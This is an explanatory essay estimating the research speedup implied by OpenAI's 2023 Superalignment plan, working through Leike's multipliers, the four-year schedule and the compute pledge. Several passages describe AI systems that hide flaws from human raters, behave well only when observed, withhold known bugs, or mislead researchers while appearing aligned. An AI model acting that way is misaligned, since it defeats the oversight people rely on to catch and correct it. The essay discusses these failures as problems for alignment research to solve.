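# The research speedup implied by OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan

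## The 2023 plan and the idea of handing alignment research to AI

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced a new research team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do the research about as well as a human expert, then run very many copies of it to do the rest, which they expected to be most of the work. The plan implies a speedup, because research with the AI system has to go faster than research without it, by enough to meet the deadline.

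OpenAI never published a figure for this speedup. The closest is an estimate by Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that summer, he said that automating nearly all of the team's tasks would multiply its research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. The speedup needed to meet the four-year deadline depends instead on how hard the problem is. An average speedup of two is enough if the human team alone would have needed eight years, but the average has to be a hundred if it would have needed 400.

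### Alignment and the limits of human feedback

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described the alignment problem as the difficulty of making sure an AI system does what people want.

In 2023 the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Leike explained it to Rob Wiblin in an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours: developers ask people which of several answers from a model they prefer, then train the model on those preferences. The method had worked better than Leike expected. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, reported that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to a model a hundred times larger that was not. The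 extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

Human feedback only helps where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater who misses a flaw in a long computer program rewards the flaw. As Leike pointed out to Wiblin, the training record fits two lessons, "make no mistakes" and "make no mistakes that a human would find". A model that has learned the second lesson is dangerous, but it behaves just like one that has learned the first whenever someone is looking. People do not become better raters as models improve, so the share of work that nobody can judge grows.

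Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge well alone. In the simplest version, a second model writes criticisms of the first model's output. The human then only has to confirm that a suggested bug is real, which is much easier than finding it. OpenAI reported that such criticisms led people to find 50% more flaws in a summarization task. However, people do tolerably well on summaries without help, and Leike did not claim that the result would extend all the way to superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans.

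### Aligning a successor instead of a superintelligence

Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) proposed first building a system that would let researchers bootstrap better alignment techniques, rather than trying to solve alignment once and for all. The title borrows the start-up term for the simplest product worth releasing. People might not be able to find a complete solution unaided, but they might be able to build a system that helps them look for one.

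A few months later, this idea was OpenAI's policy. The company listed three lines of work: training models with human feedback, training models to assist human evaluation, and training models to do alignment research. It knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. It therefore aimed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and hoped eventually to hand "almost all of the cognitive labor" to it. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing research instead of producing it.

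In the bootstrapping plan, people first align a system about as capable as the best human alignment researchers, then set it to work on aligning the next, somewhat more capable model. Once this research has made enough progress to give people good reason to trust the new model, that model takes over and works on aligning its own successor. The process repeats up to superintelligence. Leike argued to Wiblin that if humans can solve the problem for the next generation of models, an AI system as smart as those humans should be able to solve it too.

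This is an argument by induction, so it can fail at the starting case or at a later step. OpenAI acknowledged the first risk in 2022, when it said that the least capable model that could really help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without a solution to alignment. A later step could fail because a system that can align a slightly better one at human level may not be able to do so at every level above it. Wiblin raised with Leike the worse possibility that the first model is misaligned, nobody notices, and it leads everyone astray. Leike agreed that this was a central problem. He said he worried more about knowing how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned, and he expected people to stay closely involved, publish the results and ask outsiders to comment on them.

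The plan then depends on whether people can recognize good alignment research. Leike thought they could, because he believed evaluation is generally easier than generation. Choosing a good smartphone, for example, takes far less skill than making one. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because the owner of a bad phone soon notices its faults, whereas a flaw that a capable system has hidden in a safety technique may not show until the technique matters. Leike observed that fabricated research sometimes survives peer review for decades, and he acknowledged to Filan that alignment researchers disagree about which directions are even promising. He took the disagreement as evidence that the problem is hard, but still held that reading a good paper is easier than writing one.

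The steps also have to happen in order, since nobody can use a successor model before it exists, and Leike told Filan that large training runs usually take a few months. He offered this as a reason to worry less about a sudden runaway in capabilities, but it applies to alignment too. The route to superintelligence passes through several generations of models, and each takes time to train and check, however many copies of the automated researcher are at work.

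### What the automated researcher would do

An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that does alignment research at roughly the level of a human expert and can run in many copies. Leike told Filan that the team would hand over one type of task after another, rather than replace employees one by one, because AI systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The humans would concentrate on whatever tasks remained.

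Leike sorted the tasks into two groups. The first was ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it and reading the results. The second was the judgments particular to alignment: which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress on understanding a model's internals, and what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the wider field to automate the engineering in any case, so his team's job was to automate the judgments.

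Leike also hoped to do this without giving the system long-term goals, which would make it more dangerous. Each task would be small and self-contained, and the researchers would combine the results. Filan objected that "decide what to do next" only seems like a small task, because a good answer depends on the whole four-year aim. Leike replied that the instructions could include the aim, while the training would reward suggestions that a human thought promising at the time, without waiting to see how the project turned out. He accepted that this would waste some of the model's ability, because the automated researcher would not have to compete in a market. However, this approach relies on human judgment at the hardest point, and any lost ability reduces the speedup.

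### The announcement of 5 July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever signed, set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over those four years. It dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and a half-dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised compute.

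OpenAI thought that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It chose superintelligence as its target over artificial general intelligence, a lower bar, reasoning that nobody knew how fast the technology would move and it was better to prepare for the harder case. The immediate goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with vast amounts of compute. The team planned three steps to align that first researcher.

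The team planned to begin with a scalable training method, meaning a source of training signal for tasks that people cannot evaluate well. Its two halves were scalable oversight and generalization, the study of how a model trained on work people can check behaves on work they cannot. Leike described to Wiblin a way to measure whether such oversight works. Researchers train a model to distinguish buggy code from sound code, then ask another copy of the same model to list every bug it can find. If the first flags a program and the second lists no bugs, the model has information about the flaw that is not reaching the humans.

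The next step was validation, an automated search for bad behavior and for suspicious structures inside the model. Leike insisted on keeping these tests separate from training, because training a model until it passes a lie detector is likely to make the detector useless.

Finally, the team would stress-test the whole pipeline by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. Such a model might try to secretly run a particular piece of code that does nothing, so that if it succeeded, the researchers would learn something and nobody would be harmed.

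In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI counted the problem as solved only if the team also convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety, through evidence and argument, that the solution was sound. A correct answer from the automated researcher would therefore not be enough. Human experts, who by Leike's own account disagreed about a great deal, would have to study the answer and be convinced by it, and having an AI system write the paper would not make them read faster. If confidence in the solution fell short, OpenAI hoped that the findings would at least let others plan accordingly.

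OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and did not promise to reach it. Leike told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, but he didn't say by when. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the chance of meeting the four-year goal at 15%.

Researchers have continued to use the method since the team ended. In August 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI company, cited Leike and Sutskever for the idea of automating alignment research when it reported on AI agents that search for ways to train deception and similar failures out of models.

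### What was due by 2027, and what the team left to others

Filan asked Leike whether the announcement was a promise to build an automated researcher in four years. Leike answered that the researcher was an "instrumental goal", and that the team also meant to use it, within the same four years, to solve the technical problem of aligning something vastly smarter than people. The mid-2027 deadline thus applied to solving that problem, so the later the researcher arrived, the less time it would have and the faster it would need to work.

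The team left the job of making the underlying model smart enough to the many other people already working on it. Leike told Filan that the project needed a system smart enough to do alignment research and a way of getting it to do that research faithfully, and that he was not working on the smartness. When Wiblin said that many readers had understood the announcement as a plan to train a very good machine learning researcher, Leike answered that this was not Superalignment's job and would do little to help alignment in particular. The team wanted to be ready when such models came. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was not yet capable enough. Leike's colleagues had tried it on their own research and found it not very useful.

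The schedule depended on how capable models became, which was outside the team's control. If models were still too weak in 2027, Leike said, the project would take longer, "but for the best reasons", since superintelligence would also be further off. This is a sensible view about safety, but it also means that we could learn little from a missed deadline unless we knew whether the models were too weak or the methods for aligning them were inadequate.

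A model that can do alignment research can presumably do other AI research too, and so bring superintelligence closer. Leike answered that if automation benefits alignment and other AI research equally, alignment gains more because its community is smaller. This holds if both communities receive the same number of AI workers. But if both become ten times as productive, their relative positions don't change, and alignment researchers have less calendar time left.

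### Research speedup and labor multiplier

The *research speedup*, S, is the progress on the problem per year divided by the progress the human team would make in a year without AI help. The *labor multiplier*, L, is the number of human-equivalent workers, AI copies included, divided by the number of human workers. The deadline constrains S, but a company can use computing power to increase L.

Leike's remarks show that an increase in labor can be much larger than the resulting gain in research output. He told Filan that the team would probably not exceed a hundred people, and spoke of millions of virtual ones. A million virtual workers for every hundred humans would multiply labor by 10,000, but the largest gain in research output he named was a factor of 1,000.

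Workers are only one input to research. Experiments need computing power and time to run, some steps must wait for the results of others, and two researchers may have the same idea. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that even in conventional economic models of research, doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives an example for AI development as a whole. Suppose that AI triples the effective speed of the research staff, that software research accounts for two fifths of AI progress, and that scarce computing power reduces the gain by a quarter. Overall progress is then 0.4 × (2 × 0.75 + 1) + 0.6 = 1.6 times as fast as before. Scarce computing power would also limit alignment research, though the two-fifths share would not apply there. As a first guess at the speedup after allowing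 for this scarcity, the same analysis suggests the square root of the labor multiplier, which would reduce Leike's 10,000 to 100.

Nobody has settled how much a given increase in research labor would speed up overall AI progress. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to remain a constraint even with abundant AI labor, and the interviews yielded a range of 2 to 20 times for the overall pace. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that staff productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger than those it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that making the staff's labor some 40 times faster would much more than double progress.

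## The speedup implied by Leike's figures and by the four-year schedule

Leike spoke of an automated researcher that, once it worked, could deliver 10, 100 or 1,000 times the research output. He never said how much of that increase the team needed by mid-2027. That depends on the dates he gave for each stage of the plan and on how long people would take to solve the problem without AI help.

### The formula behind 10, 100 and 1,000

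Leike told Filan that the team would want to automate "99 or 99.9%" of its tasks to get a lot of work out of the system. He named three multiples but only two percentages, and he gave no formula, though a simple one fits his numbers.

Suppose a project takes the team 1,000 hours, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill 990 of them. The team now spends 10 hours of its own time on the project, so it can finish a hundred such projects in the time that one used to take. Let f be the automated share, the fraction of the team's original working time that went into tasks AI now does. People still have to do the remaining 1 − f, so the research speedup is

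S = 1 / (1 − f)

An automated share of 90% gives a speedup of 10, 99% gives 100 and 99.9% gives 1,000. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run when they can speed up only part of it.

Most of the speedup comes from automating the last few percent of the work. Automating the first half only doubles output, whereas going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. If a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, a year's worth of research takes 20 hours of human time at 99% automation and two hours at 99.9%. A prediction that AI will do "nearly all" of alignment research could therefore imply a speedup of 10 or of 1,000, depending on which small tasks people keep.

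Filan doubted that automating 99.9% of the work was compatible with Leike's wish to hand over only small, self-contained tasks. He thought that working out what it would take to get an aligned AI was a significant part of the difficulty. If people kept doing that part, and it took up 5% of their time, the speedup could never exceed 20-fold, however good AI became at everything else. Leike proposed stringing the small tasks together with a general recipe, as people were then doing with Auto-GPT, a program that has a language model work through a list of steps. A 1,000-fold speedup would require the recipe to run with almost no human help.

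### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures the automated share in working time, but Leike referred to tasks. If alignment research consists of 100 kinds of task and AI does 99 of them, the speedup is 100-fold only if the last one took 1% of the team's time. If it took 10%, the speedup is 10-fold.

The formula also assumes that people spend no time on work done by AI, not even to check it. This is a strong assumption for a plan that relies on human oversight. If people spend one minute reviewing each hour of human work that AI takes over, a speedup of 10 falls only to about 9, but 100 falls to 38 and 1,000 falls to 57. No amount of further automation can raise the speedup above 60.

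Wiblin suggested to Leike that with a million AI workers for every human, people might lose touch with what was going on, and the project could fail because it had too few staff to check the results. Leike agreed that someone had to figure out which of the work was good, and said that the team was trying to solve this problem. He told Filan that people could not look at everything, but could give each piece of work a small chance of inspection. If they reviewed one piece in a hundred, still spending a minute per hour of work reviewed, the speedup at 99.9% automation would rise from 57 to about 860. But they would have to trust the other 99 pieces unseen, so the speedup the team could get would depend on how well it had aligned the automated researcher.

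Leike also thought that a more modest arrangement, in which AI does the research and people only evaluate it, would by itself speed up the work. If reviewing a paper takes a tenth of the effort of writing one, the speedup is 10, the lowest of his three figures. The two higher figures require AI to do most of the evaluation as well.

The last large assumption is that the automated tasks take no time. If AI does 99% of the work but only ten times as fast as people, and people have to wait for each result before doing their own part, the speedup is about 9 instead of 100. Running many copies at once helps only with tasks that don't depend on one another.

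Each of these corrections lowers the speedup. However, the formula also assumes that AI does its tasks only as well as the people it replaces, and correcting that would raise the speedup. Leike expected AI systems to be vastly better than people at some things, and a better choice of experiments might save the team whole projects. Leike did not estimate this effect, which is hard to quantify.

### Thousands of years a week and millions of workers

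Leike's other figures are amounts of labor. Filan asked whether the automated researcher would become part of a loop in which AI systems keep improving themselves. Leike considered a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in capability once such a loop starts, "reasonably likely". He compared it to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and to the systems that learned the video games Dota and StarCraft, which improved a lot from week to week. He said a good way to keep up would be automated alignment researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

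In the same interview he said the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of 2023. He told Wiblin that the compute pledge would allow millions of virtual full-time employees if the team wanted them, though OpenAI's hardware and the size of its models would limit how many copies the company could run.

This comparison of the remarks uses the low end of each and assumes a team of 20. A thousand years of one person's work every week is 52,000 person-years a year, or the output of 52,000 people working at normal speed.

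| Leike's remark, at its lowest | Human-equivalent workers | Workers per member of a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years of one researcher's work per week | 52,000 | 2,600 |
| A million virtual workers | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 years of the whole team's work per week | 1,040,000 | 52,000 |

The last row is there because Leike's "years" could mean years of one researcher's work or years of the team's. If he meant the team's, the weekly figure implies about a million workers, in line with his other remark, though this may well be a coincidence because he was speaking loosely both times. If he meant one researcher's, the two remarks are still consistent as long as "thousands" means something like 19,000.

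Either way, these figures are labor multipliers, not research speedups. Leike made the remark about thousands of years in answer to a question about runaway progress, so it concerns keeping up with other AI systems, not a date in 2027.

If each copy of the model works ten times as fast as a person, 5,200 copies can do the work of 52,000 human-equivalent workers. For research that has to proceed in order, a few fast workers are better than many slow ones because they finish each step sooner.

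### The yearly milestones

Filan asked where the team would want to be after two years if it was on course. Leike worked backward from the deadline.

- By mid-2025, the team would have a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher. It would have broken the problem down far enough that the overwhelming part of the remaining work was engineering.
- By mid-2026, it would be mostly done with the automated researcher, assuming that models were capable enough by then.
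- By mid-2027, it would have solved the core technical problem of aligning superintelligence.

Under the schedule, people have three years to align a system about as smart as themselves and one year for everything beyond that. Filan wondered whether anything would be left to do in that last year. A system that can do alignment research has to be creative, make plans and think well about how AI systems go wrong. A critic might say that anyone who can align such a system has already done the hard part.

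Leike thought plenty of work would remain. A superintelligence would be much smarter and faster than people and run at a much larger scale. The team would have to align it on every kind of task, whereas the automated researcher only had to behave well on alignment research. People would also want far more confidence than a set of tests can give. He hoped for some kind of formal verification, perhaps a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but said he didn't know what a solution would look like and didn't think anyone did.

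Under the bootstrapping plan, the automated researcher would first have to align its own successors, so the final year had to include several rounds of that work as well as the solution.

### The speedup needed in the last year

Let N be the human-only time, the number of years the problem would take the human team at its 2023 pace. Suppose the team works at that pace until mid-2026, and S times as fast for the year after that. By the deadline it has done 3 + S years' worth of work. To finish on time it needs 3 + S = N, so

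S = N − 3

If the automated researcher arrives six months late, people do the first 3.5 years' worth of work. The remaining N − 3.5 years' worth has to fit into half a year, so S = 2(N − 3.5). The table gives the speedup for both cases and the automated share that would produce it under the simple formula.

| Human-only time | Speedup needed, researcher ready mid-2026 | Automated share | Speedup needed, researcher ready end of 2026 | Automated share |
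|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 | 86% | 13 | 92% |
| 30 years | 27 | 96% | 53 | 98% |
| 100 years | 97 | 99% | 193 | 99.5% |

A delay of six months roughly doubles the speedup the team needs, because it halves the time available and hardly changes the work left. With a delay of nine months, the three problems would need speedups of 25, 105 and 385. When Wiblin asked for the best argument against the whole approach, Leike first said that automated alignment research might come too late to help. In that case, he said, the team would probably continue much the same research, since better alignment methods would still raise the level of capability at which the first catastrophic failure could occur.

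Each of Leike's multiples limits how hard a problem the team could solve in four years. A speedup of 10 throughout the last year is enough for a problem that would take the human team 13 years. A speedup of 100 is enough for one that would take 103 years, and a speedup of 1,000 for one that would take 1,003. If the automated researcher arrived six months late, those limits would fall to 8.5, 53.5 and 503.5 years. So if the team had reached 99% automation by mid-2026 and the formula held, it could have met the deadline on any problem that would have taken it up to a century without automation.

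If the extra labor converted fully into progress, the four-year deadline would be very easy to meet. At 1,000 person-years of work a week, the automated researchers would do 50 years of work for a team of 20 every week. After three years on a 100-year problem, the team would have 97 years of work left, which the automated researchers would finish in two weeks. Leike nevertheless set aside a whole year. He may have expected much of the extra labor to be wasted, or he may have been rounding to whole years. Either way, we can't infer the speedup he had in mind from the labor figures.

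### How long the problem would take people

The implied speedup depends on N, the number of years the team would have needed by itself, which is unknown. Leike did not estimate it, and his remarks suggest different values. He told Wiblin that a small, dedicated team could make a lot of progress on alignment "over the course of a year or four". He told Filan that the problem felt very tractable. If N were four, no speedup would have been needed.

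But Leike also said, of aligning a system vastly smarter than people, "Maybe this problem isn't even solvable by humans who live today." He meant this as a reason to work on aligning the next generation of models instead and let AI do the rest. If we read it as a remark about time, it implies that people would need longer than a career to solve the problem. With a 40-year career, the last year of the schedule would need a speedup of at least 37 times, which means automating about 97% of the work.

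It could also be a remark about ability. Perhaps people would never find the solution, however long they worked, because it takes ideas that are beyond them. N would then be infinite, and no speedup of human-level research would be enough. The bootstrapping plan does allow for this, since each generation of the automated researcher is supposed to be smarter than the one before. Success in the last year would then depend on how capable the successors became, and counting human-equivalent years would be of little use.

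If the problem would take people several decades, the schedule implies that research must go tens of times faster in the last year. This seems a more reasonable reading of the plan than either end of Leike's range. A speedup of 10 would be too small if the problem would take people more than 13 years, and the team would need a speedup of 1,000 only if the problem would take people a thousand years or if the automated researcher arrived within weeks of the deadline.

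### How sensitive the result is

The equation S = N − 3 assumes that the automated researcher contributes nothing for three years and then works at full capacity in the fourth. Leike expected the team to hand over one type of task after another. If AI did half of the work in the third year, the team would do two years' worth of research in that year instead of one, and the speedup required in the last year would fall from N − 3 to N − 4. For a 30-year problem, that is a drop from 27 to only 26.

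It matters much more if the handover continues into the last year, because the S in the equation is an average over that whole year. Suppose the automated share rises steadily from zero in mid-2026 to 99% in mid-2027. On the final day the team works 100 times as fast as in 2023, but its average speedup over the year is less than 5, because the speedup stays small until the share is close to 100%. By the deadline the team has done fewer than 8 years of human work. If the share instead rises from 90% to 99%, the average is about 26, just short of what a 30-year problem requires. The plan therefore needed a high degree of automation already in place at the start of the last year.

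The human team would also have grown, and hiring could have replaced much of the automation on an easy problem but hardly any on a hard one. If the team had grown steadily over the four years from 20 people to 100, which Leike thought it was unlikely to exceed, and progress had risen in proportion, the first three years would have produced 7.5 years of work at the 2023 pace. The last year would then need a speedup of 2.5 for a 10-year problem, 22.5 for a 30-year problem and 92.5 for a 100-year one. Without hiring, the last two figures would be 27 and 97.

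The first three years call for a correction in the opposite direction. The team would spend them on a roughly human-level system, and Leike thought the eventual solution for superintelligence would look quite different from current methods. If none of the early work carried over, the last year would have to supply all N years of research, and the required speedup would be 10, 30 or 100 times instead of 7, 27 or 97.

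OpenAI counted the problem as solved only once it had convinced other researchers, and the time for that would also have to come out of the last year. If convincing them took three months, with no technical progress in the meantime, the speedup needed for a 30-year problem would rise from 27 times to 36 times.

These changes affect the required speedup less than the uncertainty about N does. For a 30-year problem, they vary it between about 20 and 40, while going from a 10-year problem to a 100-year one raises it from 7 to 97. The exception is a long delay in the automated researcher's arrival, because the required speedup grows without limit as the arrival date approaches the deadline.

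### Why four years

This analysis takes the four-year deadline as given and considers what would have to be true for the team to meet it. This does not mean that Leike had a speedup in mind and derived the deadline from it. He described his choice of four years in both interviews and never mentioned a multiplier.

Wiblin relayed a listener's question about whether Leike expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in roughly four years. Leike answered that nobody knew how much time there was, but that many people at OpenAI thought systems could become much more capable within a few years. The team wanted to solve the problem well before anyone needed the solution. He called four years "kind of a middle ground" between that uncertainty and the wish for an ambitious deadline that the team could still meet. When Wiblin suggested that it was the most ambitious target that didn't make people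 laugh, and a best-case scenario, Leike replied only that a lot can happen in four years.

Leike gave Filan much the same reasons. The goal had to be ambitious and feel achievable, the result had to arrive early enough to be useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast, and four years was a period the team could realistically plan for. These are sensible reasons for choosing a deadline, but they concern when the danger might come and how to motivate a team more than how quickly the research could go.

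Leike was also willing to accept a later date if models were still too weak in 2027, and to adapt the plan if superintelligence seemed likely to arrive sooner. Mid-2027 was a proxy for the actual time limit, the arrival of superintelligence.

This changes the calculation. Suppose the automated researcher arrives T years after the start and superintelligence arrives after D years. The speedup that the team needs is then

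S = (N − T) / (D − T)

With T = 3 and D = 4, the required speedup is again N − 3. If AI progress slows down and both dates move back a year, a 30-year problem needs a speedup of 26 instead of 27, so Leike was right that a general slowdown does no harm. If only the automated researcher is delayed, by six months, the required speedup rises to 53. It depends mostly on the gap between the two arrivals, which a general delay doesn't change.

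Superintelligence could follow the automated researcher by much less than a year. If it followed by three months, a 30-year problem would need a speedup of 108, and if it followed by one month, 324. Leike thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely, so his plan is considerably more demanding than the published schedule suggests. He also noted that large training runs take a few months, which offers some protection because a successor model could not appear within days.

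Wiblin asked Leike whether OpenAI was counting on a slow takeoff. Leike said that the team should prepare for a fast one, and that automated alignment research was probably the best plan he knew of for that case. He said alignment work would have to grow in proportion to AI progress generally, and could keep pace with the machines if people delegated almost all of it to them. This suggests another way to set the required speedup. If AI makes capabilities research 20 times as fast, alignment research has to become 20 times as fast too, whatever the date.

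However, keeping pace is enough only if alignment was already on course to be solved in time. If, at 2023 rates, superintelligence would take 20 years to arrive and a method for aligning it would take 30, speeding both up by the same factor would still deliver the method too late. Alignment research would need at least one and a half times the speedup of everything else. Leike acknowledged to Wiblin that an intelligence explosion would leave very little time to carry out any plan. He proposed doing as much of the work as possible beforehand, which in the formula means reducing N − T before the automated researcher arrives.

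### The odds of success

Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually work at 85%, up from perhaps 60% a year earlier, and gave Filan five reasons for his optimism. Some were about how well alignment was already going: language models know a great deal about what people care about, and researchers could measure their progress and improve on it. Another was that most tasks in alignment research have text as both input and output, which suits language models well. None of the five included an estimate of how long the work would take.

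Filan had set the prediction market's 15% against this optimism, but Leike pointed out that success within four years "could be a much harder question" than whether the plan would work. The two numbers are compatible. Someone who accepted both would think that, if the plan worked at all, it had about an 18% chance of working by mid-2027. We can't use Leike's 85% to infer the speedup he expected, because a plan without a deadline can succeed at any speed, provided that superintelligence doesn't come first.

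Filan did not name the market, but one on the play-money site Manifold asked about the same goal. It was titled *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult, would judge the outcome. The rules called for a "no" if the team dissolved and he did not believe that it had already succeeded. The market closed at "no" on 20 May 2024, soon after OpenAI disbanded the team. Traders had to consider the risk of a reorganization as well as the difficulty of the research, and the market's creator said that Yudkowsky's view of the core technical challenges would count, not OpenAI's. A low price on such a market, even at the start, would therefore have been weak evidence that people thought the necessary speedup was out of reach.

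Another forecast required only an announcement by OpenAI, without an outside judge. On the day OpenAI announced the plan, NMorrison (2023) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus asking whether OpenAI would announce by 30 June 2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. The forecast was 1% in both September 2025 and June 2026, by which time 218 people had contributed.

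## What the 20% compute pledge could buy

Leike told Filan that one of the team's main bets was to "turn compute into alignment". More chips can run more copies of an automated researcher, so OpenAI's pledge can be used to estimate how large the labor multiplier could have become.

### What OpenAI pledged

OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on superalignment. Leike explained in both interviews that "secured" meant all the compute the company had access to in July 2023 or had already ordered, but not anything it might order later.

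The compute was for work on superalignment in general, not only for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its main research bet but expected many others to contribute. When Wiblin remarked that the team might have about the most compute per person of anyone, Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it. He said his team might develop a method and pass it to another team better at running things at scale, and that team might then use a lot of the compute.

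Some coverage made the pledge sound larger than it was. A Reuters story, published by the South China Morning Post as *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’* (2023), left out the words "to date", so the 20% seemed to apply to whatever OpenAI secured over the next four years. The headline described the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power". Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote that the company would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the team itself. Wiblin introduced his interview with "over 20% of their computational resources", though he later asked Leike a listener's question about the difference. The Decoder's *Superalignment* correctly reported "20% of today's secured computing power". Leike also used the shorthand, in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’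 AI* (2023), where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Even on the correct reading, OpenAI didn't specify how much compute the team would get each year. According to a source in Kahn's (2024) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Over four years, 20% a year would total 80% of what the secured chips could do in one year, while 5% a year would total 20%.

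### A fixed amount at a growing company

Suppose OpenAI set aside a fifth of its chips in July 2023 and kept that amount constant while its total capacity tripled every year. The pledged chips would make up 20% of the total at first, 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

Tripling is a realistic assumption. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's data center capacity for the previous three years (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025*, 2026). OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* puts it at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* includes this gain and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

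| Growth in total capacity | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Fourfold a year | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

The last column matters most because Leike wanted the automated researcher to be mostly done by mid-2026. If capacity tripled each July, a fixed fifth of the 2023 chips would provide 2% of OpenAI's computing over the four years. Someone who read the pledge as 20% of all computing in that period would have expected ten times as much.

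Counting purchase orders would delay this decline by a year if the orders OpenAI had placed by July 2023 were large enough to triple its capacity. The pledged amount would then be three times as large. It would be 20% of the total in mid-2024, once the chips had arrived, and 2.2% in mid-2026.

### Why 20%, and whether there could be more

Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% and not 5% or 80%. Leike said the share had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. He thought it was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. But he said people could question whether OpenAI could keep to a much larger share, since it still wanted to train state-of-the-art models.

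One of Wiblin's listeners worried that OpenAI might be increasing investment in capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) much faster than investment in alignment. Leike said the pledge should be compared with other spending on alignment, not with spending on capabilities. By that standard, he said, it was a rise of "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

That is a fair way to judge how generous the pledge was, but it is less useful for judging whether the plan would work, because the time available to alignment researchers depends on how quickly everyone else makes AI more capable.

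Leike told Filan that the project might need much less than the pledged 20%, or a lot more, in which case the team would have to ask for it. He told Wiblin he was pretty confident that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. If asking for more chips was all that remained, he said, "I think we've mostly won, honestly." But in 2023 he didn't think any existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, so a larger pledge would not have helped much then.

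### From chips to workers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Each token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations to produce. If we also know how many tokens a virtual worker needs per second, we can work out how many workers a given set of chips could run at once:

copies = useful operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

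"Useful" operations are those the chips complete while running the model. Their number is well below the maximum on a chip's specification sheet, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The number of operations per token depends mainly on the model's size, and is roughly two for every parameter (adjustable number) the model uses for that token.

The round numbers in this example are illustrative and are not OpenAI's. If 10,000 chips each complete 10^14 useful operations a second, together they complete 10^18. If a token takes 5 × 10^11 operations and each AI worker needs 10 tokens a second, a worker uses 5 × 10^12 operations a second. The chips can then run 200,000 workers at once, or 10,000 for each member of a team of 20.

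The result is proportional to the first two inputs and inversely proportional to the others. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Illustrative value | Changed to | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 14,000 | 280,000 |
| Useful operations per second per chip | 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 480,000 |
| Operations per token | 5 × 10^11 | 10^12 | 100,000 |
| Tokens per second per worker | 10 | 100 | 20,000 |

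The figure of 14,000 chips is a rough estimate of what the pledge covered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* measures a company's computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Fighter's World's *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, a second-hand account of Epoch's work, puts OpenAI at about 1.1 million of these in 2025. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in each of the previous two years, it had about 70,000 at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is 14,000. The pledge covered a share of what OpenAI had or had ordered by July 2023, so the true number could be lower or higher.

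The higher figure for useful operations comes from the same account, in which about 480,000 chips deliver roughly 10^25 operations a day. That is 2.4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, or 12% of the H100's specified maximum for 8-bit arithmetic.

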